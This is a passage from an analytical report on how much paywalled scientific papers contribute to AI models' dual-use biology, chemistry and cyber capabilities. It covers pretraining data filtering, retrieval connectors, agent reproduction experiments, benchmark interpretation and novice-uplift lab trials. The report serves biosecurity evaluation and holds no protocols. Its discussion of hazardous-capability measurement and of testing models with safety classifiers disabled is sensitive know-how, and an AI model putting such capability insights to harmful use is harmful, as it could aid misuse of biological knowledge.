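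EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the 6.9-billion-weight experiment, complains that companies reporting safety filters don't describe their methods, how much data they removed or how this affected capabilities. It suggests that they withhold these details to protect commercial secrets and avoid copyright lawsuits. If so, the same secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether a company used paywalled papers and what its filters did to them.

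These filters all judged whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested filtering individual tokens instead. This reduced unwanted capabilities as much as document filtering did, with less damage to wanted ones. It could make a large difference for scientific papers, because a developer could remove a sensitive passage from a long article and keep the rest.

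### Filtering proteins instead of papers

Biological models trained on molecular data instead of prose provide a cleaner test of filtering. A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in millions of these strings.

The UK AI Security Institute published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, in October 2026. The study compared protein language models trained on a full protein database with models trained on versions with some or all viral proteins removed. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the database.

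The basic measure was cross-entropy,

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p_i,

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to the correct amino acid at hidden position i, and n is the number of hidden positions. A lower value is better. At 650 million weights, the widest filter raised L on viral proteins by 0.161. That is equivalent to the model giving the correct answer about 15% less probability on average, since e^(−0.161) is about 0.85. The narrowest filter raised it by 0.102, although it removed about one forty-second as many entries. On other proteins, the change was no more than 0.008 at any size.

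Removing viral proteins also made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but only at the larger sizes. Maiwald and colleagues compared each model's ranking of mutations with rankings from laboratory experiments, using a correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Filtering reduced the correlation for viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million weights and by 0.124 at 3 billion. From the smallest size to the largest, this correlation rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in the filtered ones. On other proteins, both improved almost equally.

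The filter therefore harmed larger models more because they would have learned more from the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found the same trend in ordinary language models, with up to 1.8 billion and 5 billion weights. The result also fits an experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, in which deleting documents mostly made a model lose facts it had previously recalled well. About three quarters of the harm to the largest model, measured by cross-entropy, came from the one virus family that the unfiltered protein models predicted best.

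Someone holding the removed sequences could reverse the loss. The researchers trained each model only once, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance. They stress that their tests measure predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no established method converts one into the other.

### Why sequences and prose may behave differently

A protein database is much easier to filter than a collection of documents. Each entry is labeled with its source organism, so researchers can remove the entries for a group of viruses almost exactly. Documents have no such label, so a classifier has to infer each one's subject, and the false alarms in O'Brien and colleagues' filter show how often it gets this wrong.

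A scientific finding may also appear in many documents in different words, and a filter that misses one of them may leave the finding in the corpus. The database that Maiwald and colleagues used has less of this repetition because it groups similar sequences and keeps one representative of each group. For their widest filter, they also removed close relatives of the viral proteins.

The protein models learned little about one viral family from the others. When the researchers removed only some families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families. A language model can probably infer more about a removed subject, because text includes general principles as well as particular cases. For example, a model trained on ordinary biochemistry may correctly guess how an enzyme responds to heat without having trained on any paper about that enzyme.

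For these reasons, filtering will often remove a subject less completely from prose than from a sequence database. But prose contains many details that can't be derived from general principles, such as which of two similar strains a laboratory used. If a filter removes every source of such a detail, the model can get it right only by chance.

The protein study provides no direct evidence about paywalls because all of its data came from public sources. Maiwald and colleagues note that most relevant sequences are in the public domain.

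### A comparison from cybersecurity

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot provided a rare comparison at much larger scale. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion weights, and reported scores with and without the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

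| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, attack material removed | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, attack material kept | 90.5% |

If the material had been kept, the model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor. Removing it reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, so the model made most of the gain without it.

Moonshot applied this filtering after pretraining. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company built the new model on K3's existing base. It removed security-related text from a middle stage of training, and security tasks from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. The base presumably kept whatever it had learned about security during pretraining, so a filter applied from the start might have had a larger effect.

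The test was also very different from WMDP-Bio. The model received the source code of the software and a hint, had three attempts at each task, and could succeed through general programming skill. According to Maier, Moonshot says the ability grew out of broad coding data and training, and that nobody set out to teach the model to hack. Answering a multiple-choice question about a specific fact depends much more on whether the fact was in the training data.

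The comparison suggests that the biology results on facts may not extend to skills. If some dual-use capabilities in biology and chemistry work like programming, they depend on a broad base of ordinary science, and removing the papers closest to the hazard would only partly weaken them. The analogy is limited because a programmer can see within seconds whether an attempt worked, whereas an experiment can take weeks and needs equipment and tacit knowledge.

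### From a subject to its paywalled papers

It is tempting to treat the effect of a subject filter as an estimate of what paywalled papers contribute. The two are different quantities. Let A be a corpus, F its free documents on a subject and P its paywalled papers on the same subject. Let S be the score of a model trained on whatever is in the brackets. Then

effect of the subject filter = S(A) − S(A without F and P),

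effect of the paywalled papers = S(A) − S(A without P).

If extra documents on the subject never lower a model's score, removing only the paywalled papers can't reduce the score more than removing the free documents as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 43% when trained on everything and 34% when trained without either group. Removing only the paywalled papers could then produce any score from 34% to 43%. If free reviews and abstracts repeated nearly everything in the papers, the score would stay close to 43%.

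This upper limit applies only to papers in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues used public collections of web text, papers and abstracts, which probably contained few paywalled full texts, so their filter's effect may have come almost entirely from free text. If so, the effect is not an upper limit on the dual-use capability a developer would add by licensing a publisher's whole catalogue.

It does show that free text can teach a model a good deal about hazards. In the same study, Olmo 2, Ai2's 7-billion-weight model, scored 67.3% on all of WMDP-Bio and 58.3% on the robust questions, though Ai2's published corpora should contain few paywalled papers. Some of the questions may have leaked into the training data, since the benchmark has been public since March 2024. Even so, a developer that excluded every paywalled paper but kept the free text on the subject should not expect scores as low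 as those of the filtered models.

A larger model trained on the same text might answer many of the questions that Olmo 2 got wrong, so those errors are not evidence of knowledge behind a paywall. WMDP-Bio is also poorly suited to detecting such knowledge, because its writers did not set out to ask about facts that appear in only one paper.

A filter can also miss a paywalled paper that matters, because an article about a general laboratory technique may contain none of the listed terms. The same filter may remove an abstract about hepatitis patients, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter did.

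## Accounting for papers supplied at run time

A model can still use a paper left out of its training if someone supplies the text at run time, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did with abstracts. Paywalled papers increasingly reach models this way because publishers have begun to connect their collections to AI products.

### How a search tool supplies a paper

A single uploaded article normally fits into a model's input, but a field's whole literature does not, so a search tool must select which passages the model receives. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation.

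PaperQA2, which the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse introduced in 2024, is an early example for scientific papers. In the system Skarlinski and colleagues describe, a language model first turns the question into a keyword search. Software converts the papers found into text, cuts them into chunks and ranks the chunks by similarity to the question. A language model then summarises the top chunks and scores their relevance, and the best summaries go into the prompt that produces the answer. Before answering, the system can also search again or follow citations.

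On LitQA2, whose questions ask about details in the body of a paper, PaperQA2 used an average of 14.5 papers per question. It answered 66.0% of all questions correctly, about the same as the human experts (67.7%). When it did give an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the experts. It could afford to be selective, since it chose "insufficient information" for 21.9% of the questions. The figures fit together:

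accuracy = (share of questions attempted) × (share of attempts that were right) ≈ 0.781 × 0.852 ≈ 0.67.

By the same formula, the experts attempted about 92% of the questions. PaperQA2 therefore made fewer mistakes than the experts but did not find more answers.

The quality of the language model mattered as much as the search. When Skarlinski and colleagues used two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, to write the summaries, accuracy was lower than with no summaries.

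Later evaluators have used PaperQA2 as a tool for other models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* loaded it with the source papers for all the LitQA2 questions, which "dramatically lifts performance". All the models scored below human experts in every other evaluation in that part of the report.

Finding a paper requires less text than answering questions about it. *AstaBench* (2025) describes a search agent that had only the abstract of the relevant paper for 114 of 199 LitQA2 questions. It found the right paper for 70.3% of the questions, compared with 69.9% for PaperQA2, which had full texts for all of them. The agent did better where it had full texts. The two systems also differ in other ways, so a better search method may have compensated for the missing text. But the result suggests that a free abstract is often enough for a model to find a paywalled paper, which a subscriber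 can then supply.

### Publishers' connections to AI products

Many of the new connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI assistants to outside data sources. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that developers previously had to build a separate connection for each source.

Oxford University Press's *New pilot launched to connect trusted scholarship with AI-powered research* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. From October to December 2026, selected students and researchers at Harvard, the Wharton School and Oxford can use ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for universities, to query the publisher's content. An MCP server searches the material the user's institution has bought or subscribed to and retrieves the most relevant sources. ChatGPT writes an answer that cites them.

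Wiley launched its AI Gateway in October 2025 with connections to Claude, Mistral's Le Chat, Perplexity and Amazon's cloud marketplace, according to SiliconANGLE's *Research hub Wiley launches platform to enable scientific discovery with AI* (2025). UKSG's *Wiley launches interoperable platform to power scientific discovery* adds that Sage and the American Society for Microbiology planned to join. The version for Claude covers more than three million articles, including over 900,000 in the life sciences. Anthropic's *Using the Scholar Gateway Connector in Claude* states that this version supplies the most relevant snippets of papers, and that existing subscribers to Wiley journals must upgrade to keep using it after a trial.

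Smaller publishers can share a connection to AI tools. Silverchair, which hosts journals for many of them, began a six-month pilot of its Research Bridge in October 2026 with participants including the Royal Society of Chemistry, Royal Society Publishing and the American Association for Cancer Research (Silverchair, 2026). An earlier Silverchair product, the Discovery Bridge, works with ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. Silverchair says it relies on publishers' existing subscription checks and leaves out retracted articles.

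Elsevier has built its own AI workspace, LeapSpace. Its September 2026 press release, *Elsevier LeapSpace Sets a New Standard for Research-Grade AI*, says the product uses more than 23 million full-text articles and books, including 42% of all research articles published since 2021. Some come from other publishers, including BMJ Group, JAMA Network, IOP Publishing and Sage.

In most of these arrangements, the user or their university already pays for the papers, so the connection makes them faster to search but adds few that the user couldn't already read. A deal announced in October 2026 could change this. According to Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026), six publishers, including Sage and BMJ Group, will share more than 20 million papers with Redpine, a Swedish company that supplies AI firms with non-public data. Redpine will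 pay the publishers and authors each time it uses a paper. Someone using an AI product built on this service might benefit from paywalled papers without subscribing to any journal.

Unlike a licence for training, a run-time connection to a publisher's papers leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the publisher can end it at any time. It may also supply less than the full text, such as snippets that could give the model a result without the part of the methods section needed to interpret it.

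Free articles are available in the same way. The librarian Aaron Tay reports that Claude's PubMed connector can retrieve eight million full texts from PubMed Central, more than twice as many articles as Wiley's connection covers. A researcher would have to compare a model using both connections with the same model using only the free one to find out what the paywalled articles add. Oxford University Press plans to study how access to its content affects answer quality, but its pilot had not finished by early December 2026.

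### What the full text can add or take away

Experiments that supply a model with either an abstract or the full text come closest to measuring what a paywall withholds at run time. Suppose that a model answers a share k of the questions correctly with the abstract alone. Let u be the share of the remaining questions that it gets right when it has the full text, and d the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. Then

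change in score = (1 − k) · u − k · d.

In an invented example, a model answers 40% of questions correctly without the full text (k = 0.4). Adding the full text corrects half of its wrong answers (u = 0.5) and makes 5% of its right answers wrong (d = 0.05), so its score rises by 28 percentage points. If the model already gets 90% right, the same u and d raise the score by only half a point. k is high when the abstract contains the answers or the model learned them in training. A model that handles long documents badly has a low u and a high d, so the full text can lower its score.

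### Rebuilding biological tools from an abstract or a paper

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether coding agents (models that write and run programs) could rebuild published AI tools for biology and chemistry (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*). Each agent received either the abstract of the paper describing the tool or the whole paper with its supplementary material. All agents also received training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but had no internet access.

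The researchers selected three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes amino acid sequences for a protein of a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates protein structures. The third, which they do not name for commercial reasons, designs drug-like molecules. Four agents made three attempts at each tool under each condition, for a total of 72 attempts. The score was

fidelity = 100% × (score of the agent's tool) / (score of the published tool),

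using one measure of performance for each tool. A fidelity above 100% means that the agent's version did better on that measure, not that it was a better tool overall.

Full text helped most clearly with ProteinMPNN. The table gives each agent's mean fidelity and the standard deviation across its three attempts:

| Agent | Abstract | Whole paper | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% ± 1.6 | 109.5% ± 2.9 | 8.5 |
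| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% ± 2.5 | 90.5% ± 5.5 | 8.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% ± 2.4 | 92.0% ± 9.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% ± 13.4 | 76.7% ± 7.0 | 8.8 |

The overall averages are

(101.0 + 82.1 + 87.1 + 67.9) / 4 = 84.5 for the abstract,

(109.5 + 90.5 + 92.0 + 76.7) / 4 = 92.2 for the whole paper.

The average gain is therefore 7.7 points. Its standard error follows from the standard deviations s in the table:

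SE = ¼ · √[Σ (s_abstract² + s_paper²) / 3] ≈ 2.8,

where the sum runs over the four agents and 3 is the number of attempts. The gain is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although three attempts give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation. The results for single agents are less certain. One of Kimi K3's attempts with the whole paper scored 80.9%, lower than any of its attempts with the abstract.

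Scores depended more on the agent than on which text it was given. Claude Opus 5 scored higher with only the abstract than any other agent did with the whole paper. When the researchers ran ProteinMPNN's published training code for 12 hours on the same kind of processor, it reached 89% of the published performance, only a few points above the agents' average with the abstract.

For the chemistry tool, average fidelity was 100.9% with the abstract and 99.8% with the whole paper. The measure was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid. Every agent was already close to the maximum with the abstract, so the full text could barely improve the score, and the result doesn't show whether it would help with a harder test. This is unfortunate because the chemistry tool was the only one of the three whose code is not public.

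The results for RFdiffusion3 varied too much to show any effect of supplying the whole paper. Claude Opus 5 scored 57.9%, 1.1% and 0.0% with the abstract and 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1% with the whole paper. Kimi K3 scored zero every time. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% under both conditions, but most of its output was near-copies of known protein structures. The researchers did not count any attempt as a clear success.

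### Memory of the same papers

The ProteinMPNN paper dates from 2022, its code is public, and many people have written about both, so the agents may well have trained on some of this material. Even an agent given only the abstract may therefore have had other information about the paper, which would make the comparison less clean.

To look for signs of recall, Muthupandiyan and colleagues had another language model check the record of each attempt for details that were not in the supplied text. It found clear signs in 7 of the 72 attempts and suggestive signs in another 17. Of those 24 attempts, 17 were at ProteinMPNN, which had 24 attempts in all and was the only tool for which full text made a visible difference. They also compared the agents' code with the published code. For ProteinMPNN, the average overlap was highest, at 6.3%, in Claude Opus 5's attempts with only the abstract.

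If an agent given only the abstract recalled part of the paper, it scored higher than it would have from the abstract alone, and the 7.7-point gain would understate how much the full text of an unfamiliar paper adds. But other influences could have raised or lowered the gain. The checking model found signs of recall slightly more often when agents had the whole paper (14 of 36 attempts) than when they had only the abstract (10 of 36). Some of these may be false alarms, since the checking model was weaker than the agents and may have misclassified details from the supplied paper as recall. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also suggest that the full text may have led agents to follow the original design too closely, even though the agents had much less time and computing power than the original developers.

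The ProteinMPNN result is a poor guide to how much a model would gain from reading an obscure paywalled paper. A model is much less likely to have learned such a paper's contents from other sources, so it would probably gain more from the full text. The experiment did not test this, or compare paywalled papers with free ones. It also measured the agents' ability to rebuild general research tools, which is at most one part of a dual-use capability.

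*MagTrace* (2026) is another example of how a model's existing knowledge affects the benefit of supplied text. It tested models on magnetic order, the pattern in which a material's atoms align magnetically. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.548 from training alone, 0.676 with a single literature search and 0.839 as an agent that could search repeatedly. Two other models averaged slightly higher from training alone than with a single search, because they recalled a key property of some materials that Sonnet 5 did not. The difference was within the margin of error, but a single search clearly did not help them much. All the models tested did best as agents, so a search that finds too little can make the literature seem less useful than it is.

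### Long documents and weaker models

Full text also lowers scores in some cases. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions drawn from 100 reviews by Cochrane, which assesses the evidence for medical treatments. A typical question asked whether a medical outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. Given the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had used, the best model, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% correctly.

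The researchers then compared models' results when given only abstracts with their results when given each study's full text where it was freely available and abstracts of the rest. DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8% in accuracy from the full texts. Most of the other strong models also did better with them, while most of the weakest did better with abstracts alone. The largest improvement was 24.8%, for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model.

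The gain for DeepSeek R1 is about 14 questions, if the 4.8% is in percentage points. It would be at least two standard errors only if the full texts changed whether the model was right on 49 questions or fewer, so chance could explain much of it. But the test probably understates the value of full text. Only 114 of the 329 studies had a free full text, so for the other 215, models received the same abstracts in both versions. The researchers also discarded questions that the available text could not answer, which removed many whose answers were behind a paywall.

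The 24.8% figure should also be read with caution. Polzak and colleagues limited HuatuoGPT-o1-70B to 16,000 tokens of input at a time. When the studies were longer than this, it had to process them in pieces and revise its answer after each one. It also failed to answer in the required format for more than 40% of the questions in the main test, and the researchers marked those answers wrong. Some of the improvement with abstracts may therefore have come from better formatting rather than a better grasp of the evidence.

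The general pattern is more convincing than either figure. Accuracy tended to fall as the supplied studies got longer, except in models with more than 100 billion parameters. The weaker models in PaperQA2 similarly struggled to extract useful evidence. The strongest models have improved a lot since 2025, so they are less likely to lose accuracy when given a whole paper. Someone running a small open model on their own computer may still get better answers from an abstract than from the full paper.

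### Tasks that need more than an abstract

Even a capable model gains little from the full text if the abstract contains what the task requires. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) tested models on summarizing biomedical papers for the general public, using either the abstract or the full text. Summaries based on abstracts scored higher overall, and the models produced them about five times faster. The study covered only two models and two datasets, but the result makes sense because a general reader doesn't need most of the detail that an abstract leaves out.

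According to *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), models rating the quality of journal articles generally give higher ratings when they receive the full text, but other research has not found those ratings to be more accurate.

Full text matters more when the user needs to know how far to trust a finding. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an OpenAI model rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A model that receives only the abstract may therefore present a finding too confidently, and someone planning an experiment could waste weeks on a result that the authors had qualified in the discussion. However, the ratings came from a single model,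 which may have misjudged some of the wording.

Even when a task does require the body of a paper, a model with access to it may still fail to extract the answer. In tests by Laurent and colleagues, search tools greatly improved models' answers to questions about the main text of biology papers. The tools also improved answers about supplementary files, but accuracy remained well below that for the main text. The researchers suspect that the variety of file types, such as spreadsheets and figures, caused much of the difficulty.

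Some questions need a source other than a paper. The benchmark by Laurent and colleagues includes questions that require a model to find the correct record in a specialised biology database and extract a precise value. These remained among the hardest even with tools, partly because databases have complicated structures and contain many similar names. Chemists also keep many physical properties and safety data in databases, so some chemistry questions are probably hard for the same reason. If the answer is in a free database that the model can't search properly, a better search tool would help more than journal subscriptions.

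## Interpreting a dual-use capability evaluation

Developers and outside evaluators usually report a model's dual-use capability as a percentage score on a test, often next to a lower score for human experts. Interpreting the model's score depends on knowing where the questions came from, whether the model could have trained on those sources, whether it had documents or search during the test, and what the experts could read. A reader who gets one of these wrong may overestimate or underestimate the effect of paywalled papers.

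### The Virology Capabilities Test

Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses, such as how to work out why an experiment failed. Specialists wrote the questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image.

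The format is multi-select, so a model has to choose every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Random guessing therefore scores much lower than the 25% it gets on WMDP-Bio. With five statements, for example, guessing at each one would answer only 1 question in 2^5 correctly, or about 3%.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives some of the latest scores. SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026. With OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT, roughly three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%.

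The format exaggerates the distance between the model and the experts. Suppose that every question has k statements and that a person or model judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. Then

score = q^k.

With five statements per question (k = 5), a score of 21.6% corresponds to an accuracy on each statement (q) of about 0.74, and a score of 61% to about 0.91. Real questions vary in length and the judgements are not independent, but the calculation shows how a much smaller difference in accuracy on individual statements can produce a nearly threefold difference in scores.

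The three-point gain over GPT-6 Astra is also small for a test of this size. If the test had 279 questions, the standard error of a score of 61% would be about 2.9 points. SecureBio ran the same questions at least ten times, which removes much of the randomness in the model's answers but not the variation due to the choice of questions.

Among SecureBio's other knowledge tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but worse on a molecular biology test and a test of highly specialised biology. SecureBio's earlier *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every previously tested model on three of four knowledge tests. SecureBio did not see a comparable jump with GPT-6.2 Astra.

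### Where the questions came from

Some evaluations, such as LitQA2, base their questions on published papers. Others base them on the question writers' own laboratory experience, and the answers may not be in any paper. If a reader assumes that these questions also came from the literature, a high score looks like evidence that the model trained on the right papers, when it may reflect sound general knowledge.

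SecureBio describes its knowledge tests, including VCT, as drawing on both biology research and laboratory work. A score of 61% therefore combines knowledge found in papers with knowledge that may not be, and it can't show how much came from free sources and how much from paywalled papers.

Questions based on papers can also make a model seem more competent than it is. Researchers publish their clearest images and charts, while everyday laboratory data are often ambiguous. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives this as a reason for BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. A model could do well on published figures and still misread blurred or contradictory results.

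### Whether the model could have trained on the sources

A model may answer a question correctly by recalling a source it was trained on. Someone who wrongly assumes the source was not in the training data can then mistake recall for reasoning. The opposite mistake is to take an answer the model correctly inferred as proof that a paywalled paper was in the training data.

The questions can also leak into training data or have wording that hints at the answer. SecureBio therefore ran an updated version of VCT with fewer of these shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version too, which suggests that shortcuts explain little of its performance, unless the new version is easier in other ways.

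Evaluators can rule out recall of a published answer by creating the test data themselves. For *GeneBench-Pro*, a set of problems in biological data analysis, OpenAI generated the data and graded models against known targets, so no paper, free or paywalled, could have contained the answers. However, artificial data may be tidier than real data.

### Bio-Probe and unpublished results

Real, unpublished results avoid that problem. OpenAI used them in Bio-Probe, an internal evaluation that *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length. Seven academics contributed 21 experimental results that they had obtained in 2025 or 2026 and not yet shared publicly. In each trial, the model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

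A good score can't come from recalling the results, because they were not in any corpus. It must come from reasoning, from general knowledge of the field, or from luck. If the same model does much better on published experiments of similar difficulty, recall probably explains some of the difference:

advantage from recall ≈ score on published results − score on unpublished results.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the two sets match. Academics may hand over results they find surprising, which are harder to predict. The model may also have trained on earlier papers from the same laboratories, which would make those laboratories' later results easier to predict.

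Bio-Probe is also small, with only 21 results. If each result supplied one yes-or-no prediction, random guessing would get at least 15 right about 4% of the time, so a model would need to get at least 15 right before chance became an unlikely explanation. Several results from one academic may also not be independent of one another. Turner does not report any scores, and OpenAI calls the evaluation exploratory.

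Even a large, well-matched test of this kind would answer only part of the question about paywalled papers. It would show how much a model can do without having seen the answer, but not whether paywalled text contributed to the model's general knowledge. A model trained on thousands of subscription articles about how cells respond to stress might predict an unpublished stress experiment better than one trained on free articles alone. Testing that would require comparing matched models, trained with and without the subscription articles, on unpublished results.

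### Closed-book, open-book and refused

An open-book score can come from documents the model received during the test. A reader who mistakes it for a closed-book score will credit the training data with knowledge the model looked up, and may expect that removing papers from the corpus would lower the score. The reverse mistake is to think that disconnecting a model from a publisher's collection would remove knowledge it learned in training.

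SecureBio's report includes both closed-book and open-book evaluations. It lists VCT among its static knowledge tests, which suggests that VCT is closed-book. ReproBAIT is open-book because it supplies papers to an agent. A model that scores high on both can use what it learned in training and what it is given, but a change in one score does not imply a change in the other.

Refusals can be just as misleading as documents. SecureBio reports refusal-corrected scores, which leave out any question the model declined to answer:

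corrected score = correct answers / (questions − refusals).

Leaving refusals out of the score helps measure what a model knows, but not what the public can get from it, because the released version has filters that block many hazardous requests. It can also change the mix of questions being scored. In another pre-release assessment, SecureBio reported that models which refused 35% to 90% of some test sets scored higher on the questions they did answer. If models tend to refuse the harder questions, a score that excludes refusals overstates what they know.

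### What the human group could read

The expert baseline for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) came from virologists who answered questions in their own areas and could search the internet. Reading paywalled journals usually also requires a university login. If a baseline group lacks that access, a model trained on paywalled papers has an advantage that would shrink against experts who have it.

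Giving experts questions from their own speciality raises the human baseline, since few virologists would do equally well across the whole field. Reflection AI notes that the baseline for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test also comes from giving each expert a subset of questions suited to them. The resulting average is not any one person's score on the full test, and it is harder to beat than a typical virologist's score on the full test would be.

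An expert baseline shows how a model's knowledge compares with a specialist's, but not what a novice could do with the model. Uplift studies measure that directly, though their results depend on who takes part. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) included both biology experts and students, and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

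*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, including VCT, over two months, so the results for those questions depend on very few participants. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the coding tasks, typically one each.

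### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of whether models help novices in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

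The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without those companies' safety classifiers. All participants had received four hours of training in using language models. They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the tasks did not fit together into a usable whole. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each result came from.

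The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. The counts below for each task are consistent with the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) |
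| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

Access to models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The best evidence of a benefit was in growing cells, where the group with models succeeded more often and finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025), but the trial tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons.

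So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

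The pooled estimate covers everything the models contributed, including any benefit from paywalled papers in their training data. That benefit was therefore probably modest for these models, people and tasks. It might be larger for a newer model, or for an experienced biologist, who could make better use of an obscure detail.

### Journal access in the trial

Hong and colleagues do not say whether the internet-only group could access subscription journals. Their definition of internet access includes search engines, the PubMed index, preprint servers, open-access databases and free textbooks, but does not mention journal subscriptions. Many participants were students and may have had library accounts, but the trial's description does not specify whether they could use those accounts on the study's laptops.

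Both groups could use the same websites, so a difference in journal access is unlikely to have biased the comparison. But whether participants could open paywalled articles affects how to interpret the result. If nobody could, the trial measured what models add to free sources, including any paywalled knowledge in the models. If everyone could, a participant might have found the same knowledge without a model. This matters little when the measured difference is close to zero, but a future trial that finds a large effect will be hard to interpret unless it reports participants' journal access.

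### Wrong advice from the models

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis that changes the interpretation of the results for the DNA assembly task. They examined laboratory notebooks and participants' conversations with the models. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer.

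The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had requested other items along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method.

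That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore

12 / 29 ≈ 41%

instead of 12 / 56 ≈ 21%. The counts also show where the other 65 people stopped. Seventeen never requested materials, 31 had the wrong materials or method, and 17 had a workable plan but did not finish the task.

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit. They can't know whether the 31 people would have succeeded with a correct plan. The 29 may also have been more careful than the rest, in which case the others would have done worse in the lab.

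In the conversations, the models often gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that models frequently generated incorrect sequences for this task. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

Wrong advice is a better explanation for why the models failed to help than for why the task was hard. The internet-only group had no model advice, and 14 of its 76 members succeeded, about the same proportion as in the group with model access. To produce uplift, the models had to give better advice than people could work out by themselves, and in 2025 they apparently did not.

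More papers in the training data would probably not have corrected these errors. The participants had the relevant sequences and needed to analyse them, not recall a published fact. The improvement in newer models could come from better reasoning, better training on biology, or both.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

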